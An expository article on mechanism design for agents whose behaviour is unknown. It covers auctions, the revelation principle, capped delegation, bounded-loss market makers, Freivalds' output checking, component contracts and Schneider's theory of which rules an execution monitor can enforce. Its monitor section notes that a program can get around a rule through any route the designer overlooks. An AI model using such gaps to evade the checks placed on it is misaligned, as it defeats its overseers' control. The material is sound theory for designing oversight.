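# Mechanism design for agents that may behave arbitrarily: constraining the environment instead of inspecting the agent

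## What a mechanism designer controls, sees and assumes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for participants who have information the rule-writer cannot see. It starts with a desired result and searches for rules that would produce it, whereas most economic analysis takes an institution, such as a market or a vote, as given and works out what people will do in it. Economists have used mechanism design to study auctions, the regulation of monopolies, taxation, and how a group of farmers might share the cost of a drainage system.

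Mechanism design usually assumes that participants pursue their own interests competently. Sometimes a designer cannot rely on this, because a participant may be confused, malicious or pursuing a goal nobody anticipated. She can then try to find out how the participant decides, or she can arrange its environment so that the result is tolerable however it decides. The second approach requires less knowledge of the participant. What it can achieve depends on what the designer controls, what she can see, and what she still has to assume.

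The standard example is an auctioneer selling one painting. She does not know what the painting is worth to each bidder or how the bidders decide what to bid. Some have done research, some are guessing, and one may have a reason she would not expect. Asking them what the painting is worth to them would not help much, because a buyer who expects to pay whatever figure he names has a reason to name a low one. Auctioneers still sell well because they set the rules for who may bid, what counts as a bid, who gets the painting and how much money changes hands.

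### The parts of a mechanism

Leonid Hurwicz put this into general form in 1960. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he defined a mechanism as a communication system. Participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages.

The designer sets the rules, payments and permissions and commits to them. An agent (or participant, or player) is anyone who acts under the rules and whose decision process the designer cannot see. An agent's type consists of private facts about what it values, wants, knows and can do. A message is whatever the rules let an agent send, such as a bid, a vote or a choice from a menu. The outcome rule is a function h that maps each combination of messages m₁, …, mₙ to an outcome x = h(m₁, …, mₙ), including payments. A strategy is an agent's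 plan for which message to send given its type.

The boundary is everything that passes between an agent and its environment and that an outsider can observe or set: messages, actions, payments and outcomes. It does not include the agent's type. All the auctioneer's tools work at the boundary, where she sees a bid of 7 but not whether it came from a buyer who values the painting at 7, one who values it at 14 and is bidding low, or one who misread the catalogue.

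### The second-price auction

William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* proposed a change to the ordinary sealed tender. Each agent still submits one sealed bid and the highest bidder wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three agents value the painting at 10, 7 and 4, and each bids its value. The first agent wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The others pay and gain nothing. To see why none of them could have done better, take the agent with value 7 and let p be the higher of its two rivals' bids, whatever led to those bids.

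- If p is below 7, say 4, a bid of 7 wins the painting and leaves a gain of 3. Any other bid above 4 wins at the same price, and a bid below 4 throws the gain away.
- If p is above 7, say 10, a bid of 7 loses and costs nothing. Every other bid below 10 also loses. A bid above 10 wins at a price of 10, for a loss of 3.
- If p is exactly 7, winning and losing are both worth zero, so no bid beats any other.

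The same reasoning works for any value v in place of 7. The agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price, which the rivals' bids determine, so bidding v makes the agent win exactly when the price is worth paying. Bidding v is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good for the agent as any other strategy, whatever the other agents do. As Vickrey pointed out, bidders then don't need to estimate what the others think the painting is worth, which saves effort and removes a source of mistakes.

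Charging the third-highest bid, which he also considered, would not be an improvement. Suppose the rivals of the agent with value 7 bid 8 and 4. An honest bid of 7 loses, while a bid of 9 wins at a price of 4 and earns 3. Overbidding now raises the agent's profit in some cases and lowers it in others, so the best bid again depends on guesses about the rivals.

Dominance concerns each agent's choice and does not by itself secure the outcome the auctioneer wants. If the agent with value 10 misunderstands the rules and bids 3, the agent with value 7 wins the painting at a price of 4. The painting then goes to the wrong buyer even though the winner bid correctly.

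The argument also applies only to agents who act alone. If the agents with values 10 and 7 agree that the second will bid zero, the price drops from 7 to 4 and they have 3 to share. Vickrey assumed that bidders would not collude like this. He also worried that a seller could raise the price by slipping in a fake bid just below the top one. His remedy was a trustworthy holder who would collect and certify all bids before passing them on together, and the winner would be allowed to see the second-best bid. He admitted that this would not stop a corrupt official and the top bidder from paying off the second bidder so that the price falls to the third-highest bid. The argument also assumes that the designer is committed to following the rules, and someone has to ensure that commitment.

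### The first-price auction and three kinds of equilibrium

In an ordinary sealed tender, the winner pays its own bid. An agent that bids its full value gains nothing whether it wins or loses, so every agent wants to bid less, and how much less depends on the competition.

Suppose two agents each have a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of them always bids half its value. Its bids are then spread evenly between 0 and ½, so a rival bid of b (up to ½) wins with probability 2b. A rival with value v who bids b expects to gain 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2, so the best reply to an agent that bids half its value is to do the same. Vickrey derived the general formula for N bidders, a bid of (N − 1)/N times one's value, which is nine tenths of the value when there are ten bidders. He derived it for the Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody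 stops it, and noted that the sealed tender is the same game.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. When agents know their own types but have only probabilities for the others', each compares expected gains, and the equilibrium is called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Both agents bidding half their value is such an equilibrium, but halving is not a dominant strategy. If the rival bids only a quarter of its value, an agent with value 0.8 should bid 0.25, which wins for certain and gains 0.55, compared with 0.4 from its equilibrium bid of 0.4.

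The ex post equilibrium lies between these two ideas. It is a set of strategies that remain best replies to one another whatever everyone's types turn out to be. Honest bidding in the second-price auction is an example, because a winner who later learned that its rivals' values were 7 and 4 would still have no reason to change its bid. Bidding half one's value in the first-price auction is not an ex post equilibrium. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the bids are 0.4 and 0.3, and the loser could have gained almost 0.2 by bidding just over 0.4.

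Unlike a dominant strategy, an ex post equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be best for an agent only if the other agents follow theirs. This difference matters when one agent's value depends on what another knows, as when two firms bid for an oil field and each has drilled a different corner. When each agent's value depends only on its own information, honest reporting is a dominant strategy whenever it is an ex post equilibrium.

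In this two-agent example, both formats yield an average price of one third, so the auctioneer's choice between them depends mostly on how much she is willing to assume about the bidders. The first-price result requires bidders to have the right beliefs about each other's values, expect each other to bid half their value, and be able to calculate their own best bid. Vickrey observed that when bidders differ in how strongly they are likely to want the object, or are too unsophisticated to find the equilibrium, the first-price format may give the object to a bidder who values it less.

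Assuming only that agents play a Nash equilibrium can be a weak basis for prediction, even in the second-price auction. Suppose the agent with value 7 bids 20 and the other two bid zero. The agent with value 10 could win only by paying 20, and neither of the others can gain by changing its bid. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but the painting goes for nothing to an agent who values it less than another bidder does. An auctioneer can rule this outcome out by assuming that agents choose their dominant strategies, but not by assuming only that they play some equilibrium.

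### The revelation principle

There are endlessly many possible mechanisms, some with several rounds or elaborate penalties, so a designer cannot try them all. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, in which each agent simply reports a type. It states that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. Such mechanisms are called incentive compatible, a notion Hurwicz introduced in 1972. Allan Gibbard proved the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson, independently extended it over the following years.

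The proof starts with any mechanism that has an outcome rule h and an equilibrium in which agent i of type tᵢ sends the message sᵢ(tᵢ). It then constructs a new mechanism that simulates the original. Agents report their types, and the new mechanism computes the messages those types would have sent and applies the old rule to them: h*(t₁, …, tₙ) = h(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)). If an agent lies, the new mechanism uses the message of some other type. The agent could have sent that message in the original mechanism, but would not have gained by doing so in equilibrium. So agents don't gain by lying, and truthful reports produce the same outcome as before.

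In the direct version of the first-price auction, for example, each of the two agents reports its value, and the mechanism enters half of that figure as the agent's bid. Agents report honestly because the mechanism already shades their bids for them. An agent with value 0.8 who reports 0.6 gets a bid of 0.3, which is no better for it than the 0.4 it would get by reporting truthfully.

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a wider version of the principle that also covers hidden actions. A trustworthy mediator collects confidential reports and then recommends an action to each agent, and the plan must make it worthwhile for agents to report honestly and follow the recommendations. Myerson illustrates the principle with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 100 or 20 to the buyer, and the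 four combinations are equally likely. Trade benefits both sides except when the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20.

If the two sides trade whenever there is something to gain, at a price halfway between their reported values, a seller whose value is 0 does better by lying. Telling the truth gives it an expected gain of 30, since the price is 10 half the time and 50 the other half. Claiming 80 gives it 45, since the price is then 90 half the time. The mediator therefore has to make claiming 80 less attractive. In Myerson's solution, an eager seller (value 0) and an eager buyer (value 100) always trade at 50. When only one side is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager side a margin of 20. The eager seller now expects 33.33 whether it tells the truth or claims 80, so it has no reason to lie.

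Under this plan, in one case out of twelve, a trade that would have benefited both sides does not happen. By the principle, every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure corresponds to some honest plan. A few inequalities are therefore enough to prove that no procedure that treats the two sides alike can make trade more likely than this, so long as either side may refuse a losing deal.

That argument rests on assumptions about the agents' behaviour and the designer's control. The agents must play the equilibrium the designer intends. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the principle does not address the possibility that a mechanism has several equilibria, some of them bad. Eric Maskin gave the first general solution to that problem in 1977. The designer must also control what each agent sees. In Myerson's example, an eager seller who learned of an eager buyer's report before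 making his own would expect 66.67 from lying and 50 from honesty.

The principle also depends on which theory of behaviour the designer adopts. Rubbini's *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations* (2024) gives three conditions under which it holds without the standard equilibrium assumption. The prediction must not change when actions are renamed, when duplicates of actions already in use are added, or when unused actions are removed. The last condition is the most demanding. Under some theories, an agent only has to be able to justify its choice by some reasonable belief about the others. An unused action can then still matter, because the belief that somebody might take it can justify another agent's choice. A direct mechanism removes such actions, which can change the prediction. Rubbini finds that the conditions hold for several models of imperfect reasoning, including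 one in which agents underestimate how much other agents' actions reflect what those agents know. The principle therefore requires a definite theory of how agents decide, but that theory need not assume perfect rationality.

A more practical difficulty is that, to build the machine that halves bids, the designer must know that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that both agents believe this. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson urged the whole field to weaken assumptions like these step by step. He thought game theory was good at tracing the consequences of trading rules that everyone actually knows, but deficient where it assumes that everyone also knows, say, one agent's probability estimate of another's preferences.

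In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris took up the complaint and asked when a rule that works under every possible pattern of beliefs must be an ex post equilibrium. It must be one if the designer wants a single outcome for each combination of types, or if agents value money additively, as in the auctions above, and she can set payments freely. It need not be one in general, for example in some cases where the payments must sum to zero. When a single painting is sold to buyers who know their own values, requiring the rule to work under every pattern of beliefs leads back to dominant strategies and to rules like Vickrey's.

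### Two kinds of guarantee

A designer can make two quite different claims about a mechanism, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A guarantee for every behaviour means that the outcome h(m₁, …, mₙ) lies in a stated set for all messages m₁, …, mₙ. Suppose the auctioneer adds a minimum price of 5 to the second-price rule, so that nobody wins with a bid below 5 and the winner pays the larger of 5 and the second-highest bid. Then the painting never sells for less than 5, no loser pays anything, and no winner pays more than it bid. She can check all of this by reading her own rules, without considering the bidders' motives, and needs only the power to enforce those rules.

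An incentive guarantee has the form "if agents respond in way X, then the outcome is Y." One example is "the painting goes to the agent who values it most, provided that value is at least 5," which holds if every agent chooses its dominant strategy. It can fail when an agent doesn't, as in the earlier example of the agent who valued the painting at 10 but bid 3.

A designer cannot turn the second claim into the first by writing better rules. The outcome rule uses only messages, and if agents may send anything, agents of any types can send the same messages. For example, bids of 10, 7 and 4 might come from agents whose values are 4, 7 and 10 respectively. The designer needs some assumption that links messages to types to say anything about whether an outcome suits the agents' actual values, aims or knowledge.

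The designer can choose her assumptions, though. The following table goes roughly from the weakest to the strongest, with examples from single-object auctions.

| What the designer assumes | What she can conclude | In an auction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may do anything | The outcome stays within the set that the rules allow | The painting never sells below the minimum price |
| At most k agents do anything; the rest follow the prescribed strategy | Stated properties survive the worst that k faulty agents can do | With values 10, 7 and 4, honest bidding under the second-price rule, and at most one faulty agent, the price is at least 4 |
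| Low regret: over many rounds, an agent earns nearly as much as the best fixed choice would have earned it | Statements about averages over the rounds, and none about any particular round | An agent with value 10 who meets a top rival bid of 7 in every second-price auction wins nearly all of them |
| Each agent makes its best choice given the contract, that is, the payments on offer | Which option the agent takes, once the designer knows what its options are worth to it | Under the second-price rule, the agent with the highest value wins |
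| Equilibrium play: agents also forecast each other correctly | The whole pattern of choices, and so the outcome | Under the first-price rule with two agents and evenly spread values, each bids half its value |

The order is loose because the assumptions differ in kind. Allowing k faulty agents places few limits on those k but requires all the others to do exactly what the designer prescribed. Assuming low regret constrains every agent but allows many individual mistakes. The fourth assumption is enough for a group of agents only when the rules let each agent act without guessing about the others. Dominant strategies are attractive in practice because they remove the need to guess.

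A single mechanism can provide several of these guarantees. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy with the minimum price of 5, so if the agents value the painting at 10, 7 and 4 and bid sensibly, the first agent still gets it for 7. If the other two agents bid zero, either out of confusion or by agreement, the auctioneer still gets 5.

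## Limiting actions and checking outputs

The auctioneer's minimum price protects her from every bidder, including one who bids at random, because she wrote it into the outcome rule. The same approach works in harder settings, where the designer pays money, delegates a decision or buys an answer she could not easily work out herself.

### A market maker with a limit on its losses

A prediction market trades shares in possible outcomes. A share in "rain on Monday" pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.6 can be read as a 60 percent chance of rain. Such markets often have too few traders to match every buyer with a seller. The organiser can then use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts every trade. The program has no information about the weather, so it may lose money to traders who do, such as meteorologists.

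Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described a market maker whose losses cannot exceed a limit chosen in advance. Let qᵢ be the number of shares in outcome i that the program has sold, minus any it has bought, and let q be the list of these numbers for all n outcomes. The program uses one function to set its charges:

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)),

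where b is a positive number that the organiser picks. A trader whose purchase or sale changes the list from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q), or receives money if the difference is negative. The price of a tiny purchase of outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of all n such terms, so the prices lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

With b = 100 and two outcomes, rain and no rain, C starts at 100 ln 2 = 69.3 and both prices are 0.5. A trader buys 100 shares in rain. C rises to 100 ln(e + 1) = 131.3, so the trader pays 62.0, and the price of rain rises to 0.73. If it rains, the program pays out 100, for a net loss of 38.0. If it doesn't rain, the program keeps the 62.0.

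To find the most the program can lose, suppose trading starts with no shares sold and ends at q after any number of trades. Each trade starts from the value of C at which the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel and the program has collected C(q) − C(0) in total. If outcome i occurs, it owes qᵢ. Its loss is therefore

qᵢ − C(q) + C(0).

The sum inside C(q) contains e^(qᵢ/b) and other positive terms, so C(q) is greater than b ln(e^(qᵢ/b)) = qᵢ. The loss is therefore always less than C(0) = b ln n, which is 69.3 when b = 100 and there are two outcomes.

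The proof does not depend on who the traders are, what they know, how often they trade or whether they work together. The limit also grows slowly with the number of outcomes. Ten separate yes-or-no markets with b = 100 could lose up to 693 in total, and a single market on all 1,024 combinations of the ten events has the same limit, since 100 ln 1,024 is also 693. Hanson considered this a major attraction of the logarithmic version, though he warned that calculating prices for so many combinations can be very slow.

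*LOPMM* (2026) shows from the same cost function that the organiser's loss equals b times the logarithm of the ratio of the closing price to the opening price, for the outcome that occurs. She therefore loses money only if trading raised the price of that outcome, which means that the forecast improved. If trading lowered the price, she makes a profit but has a worse forecast than she started with.

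The quality of the forecast depends on the traders. A trader who trades once and cares only about expected profit does best by moving the prices to its own probabilities. But a trader who wants the public to expect sunshine might pay to move the prices away from those probabilities, and the limit on losses doesn't prevent this.

A smaller b lowers the organiser's maximum loss but makes each trade move the price more. With b = 10, the organiser can lose at most 6.9, but buying 10 shares moves the price as far as buying 100 did before. According to *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012), a different formula cannot remove this trade-off. For a given limit on losses, some market makers keep prices steadier when the outcomes look equally likely and others when one looks nearly certain, but none is steadier than the others at all prices.

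The organiser doesn't have to understand the traders, but the guarantee also depends on her collecting what they owe and calculating probabilities correctly. For example, someone who sells shares in rain to the program without owning any must pay if it rains. Hanson's earlier paper, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, discusses how to ensure that users can cover their bets and how to stop errors in the calculated probabilities from turning the program into a "money pump".

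### How much choice to permit

The market maker accepts any trade and limits what the trades can cost, but designers often limit the actions themselves. Kleiner's *Optimal delegation* mentions spending caps for managers, price ceilings for monopolists and maximum tariffs in trade agreements. In each case, the designer chooses which actions to permit, and the agent, who knows more than she does, picks one.

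Suppose a head office must set a project's budget, a, in millions. The right budget, called the state, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the project's manager knows it. The head office loses (a − θ)². The manager always wants θ + 0.2 and chooses the permitted amount closest to that.

If the head office lets the manager choose freely, the budget is always 0.2 too high and the loss is 0.2² = 0.040. If it ignores the manager and sets the budget at 0.5, the expected loss is the average of (0.5 − θ)², which is 1/12, or 0.083. So letting the biased manager choose freely is better than ignoring the manager, and letting the manager choose up to a cap is better than either.

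Under a cap of c, the manager gets the budget it wants when θ is below c − 0.2 and takes c otherwise. The expected loss is

L(c) = 0.04(c − 0.2) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − 0.2 to 1,

which works out to 0.04(c − 0.2) + [(1 − c)³ + 0.008]/3. Its slope is 0.04 − (1 − c)². This is negative for caps below 0.8 and positive from there up to 1.2, where the cap stops mattering, so the best cap is 0.8. The expected loss is then 0.024 + 0.0053, or about 0.029.

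The right cap is 0.8 because the cap limits the manager when θ is between 0.6 and 1, and the average of θ over that range is 0.8. The cap therefore equals the budget the head office would choose if it knew only that the manager wanted more. Bengt Holmström, whose 1977 work started this literature, proved that an interval is the best permitted set in this kind of example, so the head office would gain nothing from a more complicated rule, such as one that forbids some amounts in the middle.

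The head office may not know how biased the manager is. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that a single cap is still the best rule for any distribution of agents' preferences if the designer minds large errors sufficiently more than small ones. Otherwise, the designer does better by offering several sets of terms and letting different agents choose different ones. Laussel and Long (2019) studied voters who don't know what circumstances a future politician will face or what policy that politician will prefer. The best rule for these voters is a floor and a cap, with a wider gap between them when the circumstances are less certain.

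These results reduce what the designer must know about the agent's aims, but they still assume that the agent has aims of a certain kind and pursues them sensibly. If the manager might instead choose any amount in the permitted range of 0 to 0.8, the worst case is that it knows the right budget and picks the amount furthest from it. That amount is 0.8 when θ is below 0.4 and zero when θ is above 0.4. The expected loss is then the integral of (0.8 − θ)² from 0 to 0.4, which is 0.149, plus the integral of θ² from 0.4 to 1, which is 0.312. The total is 0.461, more than five times the loss from ignoring the manager.

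The same calculations for other permitted sets give the following losses.

| Permitted budgets | Expected loss if the manager wants 0.2 too much | Worst expected loss if the manager may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.051 | 0.143 |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.461 |
| 0 to 1.2 | 0.040 | 0.765 |

Each set in the table contains the one above it, and the worst case gets worse with each enlargement. This is true in general. To prove this, let W(S) be the largest expected loss that any behaviour in the permitted set S can cause.

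- If S is contained in T, then every behaviour possible within S is also possible within T.
- The largest loss over a bigger collection of behaviours cannot be smaller, so W(S) ≤ W(T).

Removing actions from the permitted set therefore never weakens the guarantee that holds for every behaviour, even if only one action is left. So a designer who cares only about the worst case should pick the best single action herself and leave the agent no choice.

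Discretion is worth granting only if she is confident enough in the agent. Suppose she thinks the manager wants 0.2 too much with probability p and otherwise behaves in the worst possible way. Then the cap of 0.8 is better than a fixed budget of 0.5 only if 0.029p + 0.461(1 − p) is less than 0.083, which requires p to be above 7/8.

The prediction market is also a bet of this kind. The organiser could avoid any loss by refusing every trade, but instead accepts trades and risks losing up to 69.3 in the hope that some trader knows something about the weather.

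The argument assumes that the designer fixes one permitted set in advance for all states. If she can test an output against the state, she can accept different outputs in different states, even though she could not have said beforehand which output was right.

### Checking an answer from an unknown source

Multiplying two large square matrices (tables of numbers) is slow. The entry in row i and column j of the product AB is found by multiplying each number in row i of A by the matching number in column j of B and adding the results. For n-by-n matrices, the standard method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n is 1,000.

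Suppose a designer buys the product from a supplier she knows nothing about and receives a table C. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check C without recomputing the product. One round goes as follows.

1. Once the supplier has handed over C, toss a fair coin n times to get a random column r of zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, multiply the result by A to get A(Br), and compute Cr.
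3. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ anywhere. Otherwise, C passes this round.

Multiplying a table by a column takes only n² multiplications. A round therefore needs at most three million when n is 1,000.

If C is correct, it always passes. If C is wrong, the table of errors D = AB − C has at least one entry that isn't zero, say d in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the one in row i. That entry equals d times the j-th coin toss plus an amount that depends only on the other tosses. Whatever the other tosses were, changing the j-th toss from 0 to 1 changes the entry by d, so at most one of the two results can make it zero. A wrong C therefore passes a round with probability at most one half.

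Some wrong answers do pass half the time. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the supplier claims 51 instead of 50. The four possible columns r are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the last two expose the error. With r = (0, 1), for example, A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51).

Since each round uses fresh coin tosses, a wrong answer passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product from scratch. The probability bound holds regardless of why C is wrong, whether because of a broken machine, a careless supplier or a skilled cheat.

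But the cheat must not know r before handing over C, or it could choose errors that cancel out in Cr. Fixed checks have this weakness. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) shows that infinitely many patterns of error pass every check in an older scheme that compares fixed checksums of the tables.

Even with a check, a supplier who wants to be unhelpful can send rubbish or nothing, which leaves the designer no better off than if she had never asked. The check doesn't improve the worst case, as the result on permitted sets would suggest, but apart from the effort of checking and the one chance in a million, it doesn't make it worse either. She can therefore buy from anyone, and if she asks ten suppliers, she needs only one correct answer, because she can recognise it.

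This works only if the designer can say what a correct output is without referring to how the supplier produced it, and if checking the output takes less work than producing it. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourcing the computations of large language models, points out that Freivalds' test meets the second condition for a product of two large tables but not for a table times a single column. In the latter case, the check would take about as much work as calculating the answer.

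The check must also have a known chance of catching an error, whatever the supplier does. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, studied this condition for people deciding whether to accept a language model's claim. They looked for checks that require no knowledge of the model's internals, because a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how the model reached it. One of their examples is a conference schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J.

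Random checks may have only a small chance of finding an error. If a schedule breaks one requirement out of 1,000, then 20 random checks find the problem only 2 percent of the time. Freivalds' test would catch one wrong entry among a million half the time in a single round, because each number it compares is computed from a whole row of the table. How practical a task is to check depends largely on whether someone has found a similar way to make small errors easy to detect.

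Finally, the checker must carry out the check correctly. Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes and show that adding rounds catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. If a reviewer wrongly fails a true claim in 1 percent of rounds, the claim passes all 20 rounds only about 82 percent of the time.

A matrix product has only one correct value, and only that value is certain to pass Freivalds' test. But a conference may have thousands of schedules without conflicts, and an agent that draws up the schedule can choose any of them. It could give a rival's talk the slot just after lunch on the last day and still pass a check for conflicts. The outputs that pass a check form a permitted set, and the designer can guarantee only that the result will be no worse than the worst output in it. If she cares who gets the slot after lunch, she has to include that in the check.

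### Contracts between components

A designer often works with several agents that use one another's outputs. She then needs to know what the checks and limits on each agent imply about the whole system.

Computer scientists who study this question use contracts that specify a component's behaviour and involve no payment. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of runs in which a component receives the kind of input it expects and G is the set of runs in which it behaves acceptably. A component fulfils the contract if all of its possible runs in A are also in G. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) defines a contract more generally as a set of environments in which a component may be used and a set of components that count as correct. Both definitions concern only what crosses the component's boundary, so its internals can be anything.

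Suppose one agent in a company writes purchase orders and another pays them.

- The ordering agent's contract assumes that no request is for more than 100 items. It guarantees that no order costs more than €1,000.
- The paying agent's contract assumes that no order costs more than €1,000. It guarantees that money goes only to suppliers on an approved list.

If both agents fulfil their contracts, the pair needs only the assumption about 100 items, because the ordering agent provides what the paying agent assumes. The general rule for combining two contracts is

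G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not(G₁ ∩ G₂),

where ∩ means "both", ∪ means "either", and each Gᵢ already includes every run in which that component's own assumption fails. The second part of A looks odd, because it adds the runs in which one of the components breaks its guarantee. Components that fulfil their contracts never produce such runs, so adding them is harmless. It removes from the combined assumption whatever the components already guarantee to each other.

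The theory also shows when the company can safely replace an agent. The new agent's contract must assume no more than the old one and guarantee at least as much. A paying agent that can handle orders of up to €5,000 and still pays only approved suppliers can take over without anybody rechecking the rest of the system.

This lets different suppliers build parts of a car or an aircraft without consulting each other at every step. Benveniste and colleagues argue that much of the trouble in such projects comes from unwritten assumptions that engineers discover only when they put the parts together. They cite a 2008 market study in which 63 percent of integration and testing tasks in the car industry were late.

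A contract places no limits on a run outside its assumptions. If someone requests 150 items, the ordering agent may order anything and the paying agent may then pay anyone without either breaking its contract. The paying agent may also pay anyone if the ordering agent is faulty and places an order for €4,000 after a normal request. The guarantee for the pair depends on both agents keeping to their contracts, which a designer who knows nothing about the agents cannot assume.

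She can close the second gap with a limit between the two agents that blocks any order above €1,000. The paying agent's assumption then holds however the ordering agent behaves. She can block payments to unapproved suppliers in the same way. These limits turn a conditional promise into a guarantee that holds whatever the agents do, but only for rules that something between the agents can enforce.

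### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that checks every step a program is about to take and halts the program if the step would break a rule. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files work this way. The monitor's decisions can depend on what has happened so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

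A rule that such a monitor can enforce must have three features. First, it must classify each run as good or bad on its own, because the monitor sees only one run. Second, once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens afterwards can put it right, because the monitor cannot let a violation pass when the run might end before the program makes up for it. Third, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to act at some definite moment. Rules with all three features are called safety properties, and Schneider concluded that monitors of this kind can enforce only these.

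One of his examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows every action until then, and afterwards halts the program at the first attempt to send a message. A budget cap and a €1,000 limit on an order are also safety properties.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "a customer who has paid will eventually get the service" by blocking actions or halting the seller. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver, so the monitor can never tell that the seller has broken the rule. The monitor can forbid a seller who has taken the money from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can then do nothing, and halting it would not get the service delivered.

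A designer can sometimes get around this by changing the rule. If she holds the customer's money herself, she can require that the seller receive none of it before delivering the service. A monitor can detect and block an early payment. The seller then cannot be paid without delivering, though the customer may still go without the service. A monitor more powerful than Schneider's, such as one that can insert actions on a program's behalf, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

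Schneider's monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for access to the printer" is a safety property, since the violation happens when the ten seconds are up, but a monitor can't prevent the violation because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit. Basin et al. (2012) extended Schneider's analysis to cover events like the passing of time, which a monitor can observe but not prevent. Monitors can't enforce rules against leaking information either, because a single run doesn't show whether its outputs would have been different if the secret had been different.

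Even for the rules it can enforce, the monitor must observe every relevant step, and the program must not be able to tamper with it. Schneider warned that there may be many ways to send a message, some deep inside a system. The program can use any that the designer overlooks to get around the rule. The designer therefore has to know the program's surroundings very well, even though she doesn't have to study how it decides.

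If she isn't sure she has found every route, she can forbid more than necessary. A stricter rule never causes a breach of a safety property, just as a smaller permitted set never weakens a guarantee that holds for every behaviour. Schneider noted that the extreme case is a rule that forbids every run, including the useful ones.

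## Making honest reports the best choice whatever others do

A monitor can block an order above €1,000, but it can't observe what the order is worth to the agent that placed it. A designer who needs that information has to make honest reporting the agent's best choice. The second-price auction does this for the sale of a single painting. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to almost any group decision, provided the members can pay money.

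### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

Suppose three farmers must choose a route for a shared drain. The table shows what each route is worth to each farmer, in thousands of euros.

| Farmer | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 15 | 14 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, each farmer reports a value for every route, and the designer picks the route with the highest reported total. Each farmer pays for the loss their presence causes the others. If all three are honest, the drain takes the middle route. Without A, the designer would have picked the southern route, which is worth 14 to B and C, while the middle route is worth only 9 to them, so A pays 5. Without B, the designer would have picked the northern route, which is worth 12 to A and C, while the middle route is worth 10 to them, so B pays 2. C's presence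 doesn't change the decision, so C pays nothing.

By reporting honestly, A gains 6 − 5 = 1. If A claims that the northern route is worth 20, that route wins, but A pays 14 − 2 = 12 for a route worth only 10 to A. If A claims not to care, the southern route wins and A gains nothing. A's gain from each route is the group's total value for that route minus 14, so A gains most when the route with the highest total wins.

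To prove this in general, let vᵢ(x) be agent i's true value for outcome x and rⱼ(x) the value that agent j reports. The designer picks the outcome x* with the highest total of reports and charges agent i

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*).

The agent's gain, vᵢ(x*) − pᵢ, is therefore

[vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*)] − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x).

The last term depends only on the other agents' reports, so agent i can affect only the part in brackets, through the choice of x*. If the agent reports honestly, the designer picks the outcome that makes this part as large as possible, so no other report can do better. The second-price auction is a special case, in which the winner deprives the second-highest bidder of the painting and pays what that bidder said it was worth.

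The proof takes the other reports as given, whether they come from honest, confused or malicious agents, so agent i needs no beliefs about them. If no outcome has a negative value for an honest agent, it never pays more than the chosen outcome is worth to it, whatever the others report. But a wrong report can still lead to a worse outcome for the group. If B reports 100 for the southern route by mistake, the drain goes south, although the middle route is worth more to the three agents together.

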